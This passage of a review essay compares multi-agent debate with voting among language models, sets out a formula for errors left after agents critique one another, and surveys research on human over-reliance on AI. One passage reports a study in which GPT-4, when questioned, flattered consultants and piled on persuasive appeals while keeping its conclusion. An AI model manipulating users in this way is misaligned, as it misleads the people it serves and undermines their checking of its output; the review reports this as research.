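The calculation assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them, much as Asch's participants had to. The groups that solved Wason's task did so because the right argument was more convincing than the wrong ones. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate can beat voting under different assumptions. Whether it does in practice depends largely on how much more persuasive models find correct reasoning than plausible mistakes, if they do at all.

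Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested this with 23 small open models. They compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote over nine independent answers, so that both methods produced nine answers. The table shows the average percentage correct.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
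| School maths problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Everyday knowledge | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Agents in the debates changed from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%, and nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But voting did about as well or better, and debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents kept rereading one another's answers. Even teams that combined different models scored about one point lower after debating than a vote over independent answers from the same models.

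Ferreira and colleagues also found a flaw that may affect other studies. Long debates sometimes overflowed the context window, leaving agents with no room to answer, and the scoring program counted their blank replies as wrong. In one comparison, this made debate look 1.8 points worse than voting. The difference disappeared when the researchers fixed the problem.

Debate sometimes has a small advantage over voting. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o had to infer product attributes that a listing didn't state. When each method used ten calls to the model, debate got 87.9% right and voting got 86.7%. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In judging whether answers are correct, however, *SLMJury* (2026) found that no debate beat its strongest member, and that the best jury of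 three models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

Debate has worked much better when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program verified the quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Model judges' accuracy rose from 48% to 76%. Much of this gain may come from the quotations, which gave the judges evidence from the story.

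### Looking for one another's flaws

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, proposes a procedure called Flaws-of-Others. Several agents answer a question, and each then looks for flaws in the others' answers. Another agent, the harmonizer, merges the criticisms, and the first agents revise their answers. They repeat this until the answers settle. Gutiérrez's formula for the errors that remain after one round is

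remaining error rate = α × [c + (1 − c) × (1 − ρδ)]

Here α is the share of claims that are wrong at first, and c is the share of those errors that fall in a blind spot that all the critics share. For the other errors, δ is the chance that at least one critic flags the error, and ρ is the chance that a flagged error gets fixed.

Suppose 20 of 100 claims are wrong and 6 of those 20 fall in the blind spot. Each critic catches half of the other 14 errors but also flags 10% of the 80 true claims. If the critics work independently and every error they catch gets fixed, the results are as follows.

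| Number of critics | Errors remaining | True claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 22 |
| 10 | 6 | 52 |

More critics of the same kind can never reduce the errors below 6. Gutiérrez recommends adding something different, such as new evidence, a tool, a formal check or a human expert.

Kohli's results suggest roughly how large the blind spot might be. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs of sentences, and a typical model was wrong on 325, so about 16% of a typical model's errors were on pairs that every other model also got wrong. At least one other model was right on the rest, though it was often outvoted. The models chose labels rather than criticising one another's work, so the figure could be quite different for Flaws-of-Others.

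The formula assumes that fixing one claim never damages another, and it treats false alarms only as extra work. But models often abandon right answers when someone objects. With ten critics in the example, there would be 52 false alarms and only 14 errors that revision could fix, so the revisions could easily introduce more errors than they fix.

Gutiérrez also models what happens over many rounds. In an example whose inputs Gutiérrez chose rather than measured, 60% of statements end up false when a network works alone, 24% when one outside partner checks it, and under 5% in a system of nine agents. The nine-agent result also depends on a version of the model in which the rate of correction can grow without limit. In the version where each error gets at most one correction per round, the same inputs leave at least 7% of statements false, however many agents take part. Neither version includes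 the shared blind spot.

Anyone using several critics must also decide how many must object before a claim is sent back. One objection is enough if missing an error would be very harmful, but more should be required if false alarms would be. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measures how the errors of 28 models coincide on four tasks and uses this to choose how many objections to require. The method predicted losses on new items, but it first needs examples with known answers.

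### People checking models

*Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) describes a manager who writes emails in Hebrew, has a language model translate them into Thai, and sends them with no reliable way to check their tone or meaning. The article argues that people ask leading questions, stop when they get a fluent answer they like, and treat that answer as independent confirmation. It calls the result artificial confidence. The article doesn't measure this effect, but experiments support parts of its argument.

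Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' accuracy with people's estimates of it. People who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them trust the answers more, even when the answers were no more accurate.

Over-reliance on a model can also make people less accurate than working alone. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave staff at the Boston Consulting Group a business case designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it.

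Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 of the firm's consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's recommendation about which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers analysed 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologized, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept the same conclusion. When they questioned it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because that figure includes those who didn't try to validate the output.

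This seems to conflict with experiments in which models abandoned their answers as soon as a user objected. The wording of the challenges may explain the difference. Many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, which invites a model to give more reasons for its answer, whereas users in the other experiments often said that the answer was wrong or suggested a different one. The study had no comparison group that challenged the model differently, so we can't tell from it which kinds of question would have worked better.

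The commentator Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. The first objection is a good reason not to assume that current models respond the same way. The second is less convincing, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues designed their clothing-brand case to have a correct answer.

According to Walsh, the researchers advise companies to train staff to recognise persuasive tactics, check facts outside the chat and have separate models criticise the output. The study did not test these measures. Checking facts elsewhere is sound because it brings in new evidence. A separate model may help less than the researchers hope if it shares the first one's mistakes.

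Other experiments have tested ways of helping reviewers. Steyvers and colleagues found that when a model's explanations expressed doubt in line with its internal confidence, people's trust matched its accuracy more closely and they could better tell its right answers from its wrong ones. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. They could check each criticism against the original text, which is easier than finding the flaw unaided.

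Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI system's advice. Some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation, while others had to wait for it or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing people an explanation did. Deciding first also keeps the person's judgement independent of the system's, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that the answer is right. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that chooses its software by user satisfaction would probably drop them.
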